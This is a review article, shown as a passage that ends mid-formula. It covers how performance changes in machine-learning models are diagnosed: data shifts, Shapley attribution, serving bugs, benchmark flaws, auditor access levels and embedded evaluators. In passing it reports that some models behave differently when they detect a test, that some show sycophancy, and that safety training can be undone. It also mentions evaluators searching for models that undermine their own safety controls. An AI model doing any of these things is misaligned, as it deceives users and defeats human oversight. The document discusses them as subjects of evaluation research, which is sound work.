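# How explanation methods help evaluate machine-learning models and diagnose changes in their performance

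## Performance changes and what it means to explain one

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from past examples how to predict or produce something, such as a patient's risk of dying, a software repair, or the next word of a text. Its performance can change. It may do worse today than it did last year, worse in one place than in another, or worse than the version it replaced. The people who run the model then want to know why, and researchers have built methods to look for the cause in the data, in explanations of the model's outputs, and in its internal workings.

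Three Dutch hospitals use a model called Pacmed Critical to help doctors decide when a patient can leave the intensive care unit (ICU). It estimates the risk that the patient will return to the unit or die within seven days. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained one version on each hospital's records and tested it on the other hospitals' patients. They scored each version by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect model scores 100%. The version from Amsterdam's academic hospital scored 76.5% on that hospital's own patients and 69.2% on patients at Maasstad, a teaching hospital in Rotterdam.

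The study's other figures suggest that the model's score fell by 7.3 points in Rotterdam mainly because the patients were different, not because a model fitted to Amsterdam was unsuitable there. Nearly half of Amsterdam's test patients came from heart surgery, which Maasstad does not perform, and the model ranked those patients unusually well. On Amsterdam's remaining patients it scored 68.1%, slightly below its score at Maasstad, so excluding heart-surgery patients leaves hardly any drop to explain. A version trained on Maasstad's own records reached only 70.9% there, recovering 1.7 of the 7.3 lost points.

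A model's performance can change by very different amounts when it moves to a new hospital. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, pooled 82 studies that tested ICU models at new hospitals. The AUROC fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, but individual results ranged from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 39. The average is therefore little help to a hospital whose own model has got worse.

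### Performance as an average loss

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. For the ICU model, $x$ is a patient's record and $f(x)$ is a probability. The label $y$ is the true outcome, and a loss $\ell(y, f(x))$ measures how wrong the prediction was. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. For probabilities, a common loss is the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $y$, whose average is the Brier score.

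Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, write performance as the average loss over a distribution $D$, meaning the whole population of cases that the model meets:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

The source data are the data first used to measure performance, and the target data are the later or different data. The performance change is $\mathrm{Perf}(D^{\text{target}}) - \mathrm{Perf}(D^{\text{source}})$. Because $\mathrm{Perf}$ is a loss, a positive change means the model got worse.

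An evaluation estimates $\mathrm{Perf}(D)$ by running the model on a sample of cases, scoring each one and averaging the scores. Because samples are finite, some apparent changes are noise. The choice of score also affects which errors an evaluation detects. The AUROC does not fit the formula, because it compares pairs of patients instead of scoring each one. It also depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling every risk would leave it unchanged. Dam and colleagues found that the models from the other two hospitals overstated the risk of Amsterdam's heart-surgery patients three- to fourfold, an error that the AUROC can miss.

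### Four places where the cause may lie

A measured change can come from the data, from the model, from the system that serves the model, or from the measurement.

A population of cases can be described by how often each input occurs, $p(x)$, and how likely each outcome is given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. If only $p(x)$ changes, the change is called a covariate shift. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ is an outcome shift, which many authors call concept drift. Suppose a model predicts the length of a drive to work from the weather and the hour. A wet November causes a covariate shift if there are more rainy mornings but drives in the same weather at the same hour take as long as before. This shift hurts the model's overall performance only if the model already did worse on rainy mornings. If the city then closes a bridge, and drives take longer in the same weather at the same hour, that is an outcome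 shift.

Different causes of a drop in performance can call for different repairs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds for whom the model was already less accurate, in which case reweighting the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland could help. Or people with the same demographics may have different chances of having a job in the two states, in which case someone may have to collect new data in Maryland.

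Real shifts often combine covariate shift and outcome shift. The review *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes how COVID-19 changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis at one US hospital. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital withdrew the algorithm. The fall in cases points to an outcome shift. But a fixed algorithm raises more alerts only if its inputs change, so a covariate shift must have occurred too.

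**Model.** If a developer has retrained or replaced the model, $f$ differs. The cleanest check is to run the old and new versions on the same cases, so that differences in the data cannot explain the performance gap. Performance can also decline when the model is unchanged. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems whose parameters stayed fixed after deployment, and all four declined from their earlier test results. The decline correlated more strongly with changes in which data arrived and when it arrived than with changes in the patients. These are correlations from a single healthcare organisation.

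A model's **serving system** is the software that supplies its input and delivers its output to users. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) separated this software's effect on performance from the effect of time. Their model predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan will catch a *Clostridioides difficile* infection. It had an AUROC of 0.778 on 2019–20 records from a research database and 0.767 in live use in 2020–21. The team later pulled the 2020–21 records from the research database too, and the model scored 0.783 on them. So AUROC did not fall with the passing year (it rose by 0.005), and the live data feed lowered it by 0.016.

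The design is good, but the result is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the whole gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes no decline. The apparent cause of the change also depends on the performance measure. The Brier score supports the opposite conclusion, since it worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 with the year and then only to 0.189 with the live feed.

Large language models have longer chains of software around them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another, in the compiler for one type of chip, could remove the most probable next word from the candidates.

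**Measurement.** Sometimes the test is wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed.

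That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and at least some of that slowdown was due to flaws in the test. Other errors raised scores. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes, presumably from its training data.

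Scores also depend on the setup used to run a test. The research group Epoch AI runs the same benchmark, and in February 2026 it upgraded the tools, software environments and text limits that it gives to models. Scores then rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI had recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken too, including some whose tests reject good fixes and some whose tests pass incomplete ones.

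A test flaw that shifts the scores of two versions of a model equally cancels out in the difference between them. Flaws distort the comparison when they affect the versions differently, for example because the newer one has seen more of the test answers, or when they cap both scores.

### Dividing a change among its causes

Often several things have changed at once, and someone wants to know how much each contributed to the change in performance. Suppose a readmission model moves from hospital A to hospital B. Of every 100 patients, A has 80 routine and 20 complex ones, while B has 40 routine and 60 complex ones. At A the model is wrong for 1 in 10 routine patients and 3 in 10 complex ones. At B complex patients also fare differently after discharge, and the model is wrong for 5 in 10 of them.

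| Patient mix from | Link from record to outcome from | Errors per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| B | A | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| A | B | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| B | B | 4 + 30 = 34 |

The 20 extra errors have to be divided between the change in the mix and the change in the link. If the mix changes first, it adds 8 errors and the link then adds 12. If the link changes first, it adds 4 and the mix then adds 16. The split depends on the order because the shifts compound. B has a larger number of complex patients, and the model does worse on each of them.

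The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders of changing the factors. The mix gets (8 + 16) / 2 = 12 and the link gets (12 + 4) / 2 = 8. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard two-way split, which always changes the inputs first. On these numbers, that split would give 8 to the mix and 12 to the link, making the link the larger factor instead of the mix.

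For any set $C$ of factors, let $\mathrm{Val}(S)$ be the performance change when only the factors in $S$ have changed. The share of factor $d$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(d) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{S \subseteq C\setminus\{d\}} \binom{|C|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(\mathrm{Val}(S\cup\{d\}) - \mathrm{Val}(S)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is what $d$ contributes when added to the factors in $S$, and the weights in front give equal weight to every order in which the factors can be added. Even ten factors give 1,024 combinations.

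The rule guarantees that the shares sum to the total, here 12 + 8 = 20, and that a factor that did not change gets zero. It does not guarantee that the shares correspond to causes. Take a model that predicts flu from a cough. In an epidemic, more people have flu, but flu is no more likely to make them cough than before. More people now cough (covariate shift), and a person with a cough is more likely to have flu (outcome shift). The split would assign a share to each shift, even though only the prevalence of flu had changed.

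Zhang and colleagues show this algebraically. A model predicts $y$ as $\phi x$ and is scored by squared error. In the first case, $y$ causes $x$, and the mean of $y$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. In the second, $x$ causes $y$, and the mean of $x$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. The loss changes by $(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ in both cases, but the whole change should be attributed to $y$ in the first and to $x$ in the second. Observed data generally can't show which case applies, so an analyst has to learn the causal direction from another source. The analyst also has to estimate the two middle rows of the table, because they describe hospitals that do not exist.

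### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency and interpretability are often used interchangeably. Transparency is how much outsiders can see of a model and how it was made, and evaluators differ widely in the access they get. Interpretability is how well people can understand how the model arrives at its outputs. A language model whose billions of parameters anyone can download is fairly transparent but hardly interpretable. If a vendor keeps a ten-item risk score secret, the score is hardly transparent, even though it is fairly interpretable.

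An explanation is an understandable account of why a model produced an output. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, note that the literature uses "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Their definition requires an explanation to be both accurate and easy to understand. An account is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, which plausible accounts do not always do.

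Explaining a model's output differs from explaining a change in its performance, though the Shapley value can be used for both. Dividing a single prediction among the input variables gives a feature attribution. This calculation doesn't use labels, so it can miss a change in performance, which depends on them. Suppose the same kinds of patients keep arriving, but more of them relapse because their wards have lost nurses. The model receives the same records and computes the same risks, so the explanations of those risks don't change either, and the drop in performance can be detected only from the outcomes.

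### Detecting, diagnosing and deciding

Detecting a performance change means establishing that performance differs, while diagnosing it means finding the cause. Someone must then decide what to do. Averages can make an important change hard to detect. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. The two-point difference may be unimportant, or it may hide a serious loss of accuracy for one group of patients.

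Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, went through all three steps in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that users began to complain in early March, and that at first neither the company's evaluations nor its own staff's use reproduced the problem. One useful fact came quickly: the programming interface through which other software reaches the same models was unaffected. That pointed to the product built around the models. The company eventually found three separate changes, each of which had reached different users on different dates:

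- a lower default for how long the model reasons before it answers;
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle for an hour;
- an instruction to keep answers short.

To test the third, engineers removed lines of the instructions and reran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The bug clearly needed fixing, but Anthropic had lowered the reasoning default on purpose to cut long waits. Even knowing that this made answers worse, the company still had to decide whether the speed was worth it. It restored the old setting because users said they preferred better answers.

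A good diagnosis can save a team a lot of work. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that some clinical models recover once someone corrects a technical error, such as one introduced by a revised data standard. Teams can also act without a confirmed diagnosis. During the 2025 incidents, Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway.

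## What an evaluator can test with different kinds of access

Anthropic could find the faults in Claude because it could inspect its own servers, code and release dates, while users could see only Claude's answers. Many people who need to explain a performance change are in the same position as those users. Two well-known cases show what they can and can't find out.

### Two changes that outsiders could not explain

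*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023, compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on a set of 500 numbers. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that GPT-4 had lost any ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that calls every number prime would score 100% and one that calls every number composite would score 0%, though neither can tell primes from composites. After trying composite numbers too, they concluded that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The programs had failed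 because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test tried to run the marks as well.

In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's revised study, accuracy on 500 primes and 500 composites fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the critics' account fits the June result but not the March one. With the formatting marks removed, about 70% of the June programs ran, more than in March.

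Better tests had settled much of the argument about what changed. The revised study suggested that the June version followed users' instructions less closely, including the instruction to reason step by step. Outsiders could not check what in the training might have caused this, because they did not have the training data or either version's weights.

Users had even less information in August and September 2025, when the three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude. The bugs overlapped in time and affected different platforms at different rates, so some users reported a sharp decline while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server. Their later requests tended to go to the same server, so some of these users got bad answers repeatedly. Another bug put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English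 answers. Users could report these symptoms, but they could not see the routing rules and compiler that caused them.

Even Anthropic needed weeks to trace a decline in Claude's performance, according to its September 2025 account. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, they had again noticed a decline that only the company could trace.

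### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor may have.

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs. The users of GPT-4 and Claude had this.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal quantities, such as the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes an input.
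- **White-box access** covers everything inside the model: its weights (the numbers it learned in training), all its activations, and its gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

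The first three kinds of access form a scale, while outside-the-box access is separate from it. An auditor can have a model's weights and know nothing about its training data, or have the data without the weights. The Michigan team needed two sets of records for the same patients to separate the effect of a live data feed from the effect of a passing year, and inspecting the model's weights could not have replaced those records.

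With black-box access, an evaluator can run a test set, try handwritten inputs that might make the model fail, and try inputs that have already made another model fail. Grey-box access makes some of these measurements more precise. Suppose the old version of a model gives the right one-word answer to a question with probability 60%, and the new version with probability 55%. If an evaluator samples 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to reliably detect the 5-point drop. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can see the drop after one query to each version.

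With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the model still has but no longer shows. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning can also help diagnose a drop in performance. If a few examples restore an ability that a new version seemed to have lost, the new version probably still had it.

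Outside-the-box access lets the auditor trace a problem to a development decision. It also helps the auditor judge a repair by examining the data used for it and the weights before and after.

### Why sampling outputs leaves gaps

A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Suppose an auditor draws $n$ inputs at random and the model handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So 3,000 tests without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

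That calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Some failures depend on a rare trigger, such as a phrase an attacker planted in the training data, and a random sample may never include it.

Casper and colleagues raise further problems, two of which matter especially for diagnosis. A commercial system often combines a model with separate filters that screen inputs and outputs, so someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model or a filter has changed. A language model's justification for an answer also tends not to match the computation that produced the answer, so asking the model is a poor way to find the cause of an error.

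Their example of what internal access adds concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't, but with white-box access, the auditor can also train a small classifier on the model's activations to detect whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model may not be representing the user's politics, in which case it can't adapt to them. This failure is better evidence that the model doesn't adapt than the examples are, but it isn't proof, because the information may be there in a form the classifier can't detect. A classifier that succeeds proves even less, because the model may represent the user's politics without using them.

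*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because this access gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. Documents may describe a system that the company no longer runs, and a copy of the weights doesn't include the servers that run the model. In the Claude case, an auditor who studied only the weights would have found nothing wrong, because the weights were fine.

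The same work overstates the reliability of black-box results when it calls them "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Requests that went to a healthy Claude server did not reveal the faults in other servers, and some recent models behave differently when they detect a test.

### Which question needs which access

An evaluator can work backwards from the question to the access it requires.

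| Diagnostic question | Access to the model | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Has accuracy changed? | Outputs | Labelled cases; the old version or its saved answers |
| Has the average prediction shifted? | Outputs | Inputs from both periods, but no labels |
| How much of the change comes from the mix of inputs, and how much from their link to outcomes? | Outputs, to compute the loss on each case | Labelled data from both settings |
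| Does the fault lie in the model or in the serving system? | Outputs of the model alone and of the whole product | Server logs, settings and release dates |
| Does the new version still have an ability that it no longer shows? | Fine-tuning | Examples of the task |
| What differs inside the two versions? | Activations from both | A working copy of the old version |
| Which training examples produced a behaviour? | Often weights and gradients | The training data |

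An evaluator can estimate how much each data shift contributed to a change in performance without access to the model's weights, because the calculation uses only the loss on each case. A hospital can do this for a vendor's secret model if it can obtain a prediction for every patient. It also needs labelled cases from the place where the model first did well. The vendor may be the only one who has those, so its test data may be more useful to the hospital than its source code.

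If a developer deletes the old version of a model when the new one arrives, nobody can compute the old version's activations to compare the two internally, and saved answers can't replace those activations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside researchers also need lasting access to a superseded model to repeat earlier tests on it. An organisation that wants to explain future changes should keep each old model runnable, along with a sample of its inputs and their eventual outcomes.

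The training data are the hardest to obtain because they are commercially sensitive and, for large language models, enormous. Without them, an evaluator may be able to tell which internal feature drives a new behaviour but not where the feature came from.

### Three levels of access and the EU Code of Practice

Companies that make the most powerful AI models let outside evaluators test some of them before release. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should give these evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and the time available, and match each level to one of the standards mentioned in the Code.

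| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions from different points in training, a version without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | Minimal, such as the standing instructions and the topics covered in training | At least 20 | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also next-word probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 | "The state of the art" |
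| AL3 | White-box: also all activations and gradients | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 | "More innovative" |

The boundaries between kinds of access are partly a matter of convention. Casper and colleagues count all fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box.

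The access levels are meant for testing dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but they also matter for diagnosing changes in performance. With AL1, an evaluator can establish that two versions of a model differ, and with AL2, measure the difference more precisely. Only AL3 lets the evaluator fully compare their internal workings. AL3 includes a breakdown of the training data but not a copy, so the evaluator would still need the developer's help to trace a behaviour to particular examples.

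The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation, which they acknowledge is open to dispute. In practice, access has also fallen short of the lowest level. Under the Code, 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a model whose weights are secret.

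By May, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wanted a higher standard. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), its paper, argues that the state of the art for some safety tests should already include access to activations, which Charnock and colleagues place beyond it. The paper also argues that if a company's own staff used some form of access in their evaluation, outside evaluators should get an equivalent. With this rule, nobody has to define in advance which techniques count as state of the art.

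### The objections of security and staffing

Companies have reasons to refuse evaluators some kinds of access. An evaluator who can read next-word probabilities may be able to work out the size of a model's internal layers, and gradients may reveal more. If notes on how to get round a model's safeguards leaked, they would help criminals. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

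Most of the replies rely on keeping the model where it is. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like through an interface but can't copy the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. This is difficult because a request that looks harmless can reveal a lot about the model. For example, someone may be able to reconstruct the weights from the product of weights and activations. The paper therefore suggests a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

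The other main option is for auditors to examine the model at the company's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may pose a larger risk of leaks than auditors do, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another.

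Attackers also target evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. According to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incidents strengthen the case for keeping secrets on the developer's premises, because attackers can't steal them from an evaluator that doesn't hold them.

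The staffing objection is that safeguards and supervision take up the time of people the company needs elsewhere, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that common standards would shorten negotiations and that a single liaison officer could handle most requests. They also infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the burden, because companies often submit to outside assessments that no law requires. That inference is weak, because a company that volunteers for a one-week black-box test has shown only that such a test is worth the burden, and a month of white-box work is far more burdensome.

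### Evaluators inside the companies

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) described on-site evaluation as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". In 2026, two leading companies began to allow it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions.

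The first large result concerned an improvement in performance. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and how much of the acceleration was due to AI doing research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at the company from August 12 to October 29 and together worked about as many hours as 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

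METR estimated that scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Eleven weeks of deep access produced a fairly firm finding that progress was faster, but only a tentative one about the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to read it, so some of the uncertainty did not come from limited access.

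Readers can't judge that evidence for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. In an earlier METR exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI redacted much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

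The access did allow METR to correct what the public had been told. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where its central estimate was just under two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

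Some critics doubt that such a team can restrain its host company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last point is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. It casts more doubt on METR as an enforcer than as a source of information. The disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that the team will contradict its host in public.

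OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site examination of how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own safety training or controls during training and internal use.

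Apollo Research had argued in September for access at these earlier stages. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Early access also helps evaluators diagnose changes in performance, because an evaluator who sees several versions from the same training run can find out when a behaviour first appeared, which narrows the search for its cause.

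In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not meet the pledge. Apollo Research had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. By December 4, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) had reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too much for the team to reach a definite finding. Without the right to disclose such limits, a report of "no problem found" might reassure readers even though the evaluators had not been able to look.

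### Models that are interpretable by design

Even with full access, an evaluator may not be able to understand a model. But some models are simple enough for people to read their workings directly, and for these an evaluator can calculate certain diagnoses exactly.

The simplest case is a model that adds up weighted inputs:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

In a linear model with weights $w_j$, if the average of each input $j$ moves from $\bar{x}_j$ to $\bar{x}'_j$, the average prediction moves by exactly $\sum_j w_j(\bar{x}'_j - \bar{x}_j)$. Suppose a readmission score adds 2 percentage points of risk for every ten years of age and 3 points for each earlier admission. If a new hospital's patients are on average five years older and have 0.5 more earlier admissions, the average predicted risk rises by 1 point because of age and 1.5 points because of earlier admissions. This split doesn't depend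 on the order in which the inputs change, and the evaluator only has to estimate the averages.

This accounts for a prediction shift. A performance change also depends on the outcomes, but a decision tree allows an exact calculation there too. A tree sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. Let $p_g$ be the share of cases in group $g$ and $e_g$ the error rate there, with a prime for the target data. The change in the overall error rate is

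$$\sum_g (p'_g - p_g)\,\frac{e_g + e'_g}{2} \;+\; \sum_g \frac{p_g + p'_g}{2}\,(e'_g - e_g)$$

The first sum is the part due to different group sizes, and the second is the part due to different error rates within groups. The move from hospital A to hospital B fits this formula if the model is a tree with two groups, routine and complex patients. The sums are then 12 and 8 extra errors per 100 patients, the same as the Shapley values. For prediction shifts, a method called ShapShift gives exact shares for decision trees.

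The interpretation can be wrong even when the arithmetic is exact. The error rate among complex patients may rise because the same kinds of patients now have different outcomes, which is an outcome shift. It may also rise because the sickest patients now make up more of the group, which is a covariate shift that the tree doesn't show because it groups patients too coarsely.

Developers have begun to build language models on a similar principle. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with 8 billion parameters that has to route most of its computation through "concepts". About 33,000 of these are topics or tones that the developers specified, and the model found about 100,000 more on its own. The score that it gives to a possible next word $v$ is a plain sum:

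$$z_v = \sum_k a_k w_{kv} + r_v$$

Here $a_k$ is how active concept $k$ is, $w_{kv}$ is how strongly that concept favours word $v$, and $r_v$ is the remainder that no concept accounts for. If the model answers two versions of a question differently, an evaluator can list exactly how much each concept contributed to the difference. The evaluator can also switch a concept off and see whether the answer changes back.

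On text that the model had not seen in training, more than 84% of the contribution to its outputs came through concepts, and removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the sum covers only the last step of the computation. An ordinary neural network still computes how active each concept is, and the sum does not show why it activated one concept and not another. The model also found most of the concepts itself, so a person still has to work out what they mean.

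How much worse such a model performs than a complex one depends on the task. For tables of meaningful variables, such as hospital records, the difference may be close to zero. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that complex models often do no better than simple ones on this kind of data. A hospital can check this by training both kinds on the same records.

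There is less evidence for language models. Guide Labs found that Steerling-8B had a higher average score on seven benchmarks than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two models of similar size, despite using less training computation. Its average was close to those of models trained with two to ten times as much computation. That is a good result for a design that many people would expect to hurt performance. But the two models it beat date from 2023, and the models in the comparison differ in their training data as well as their design. Measuring how much the concepts themselves reduce performance would require training an otherwise identical model without them. Steerling-8B is also far smaller than the leading commercial models, and how much the concepts would reduce performance at that scale is unknown.

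## Checking whether a good score rests on the wrong cue

Most models are harder for people to read than a linear score or a decision tree. To find out what these models rely on, people use explanation methods, many of which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. One important use is to check whether a model with a good score has learned its task or found a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in general.

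Researchers often call reliance on the wrong cue Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to respond to his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he couldn't see a human face.

### How a shortcut causes a later drop

Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of the pneumonia cases in its training and test data come from one ward, whose machine prints a letter in the corner of each image. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases in which the letter points to the right diagnosis, $a$ the model's accuracy on those cases, and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

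$$\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b$$

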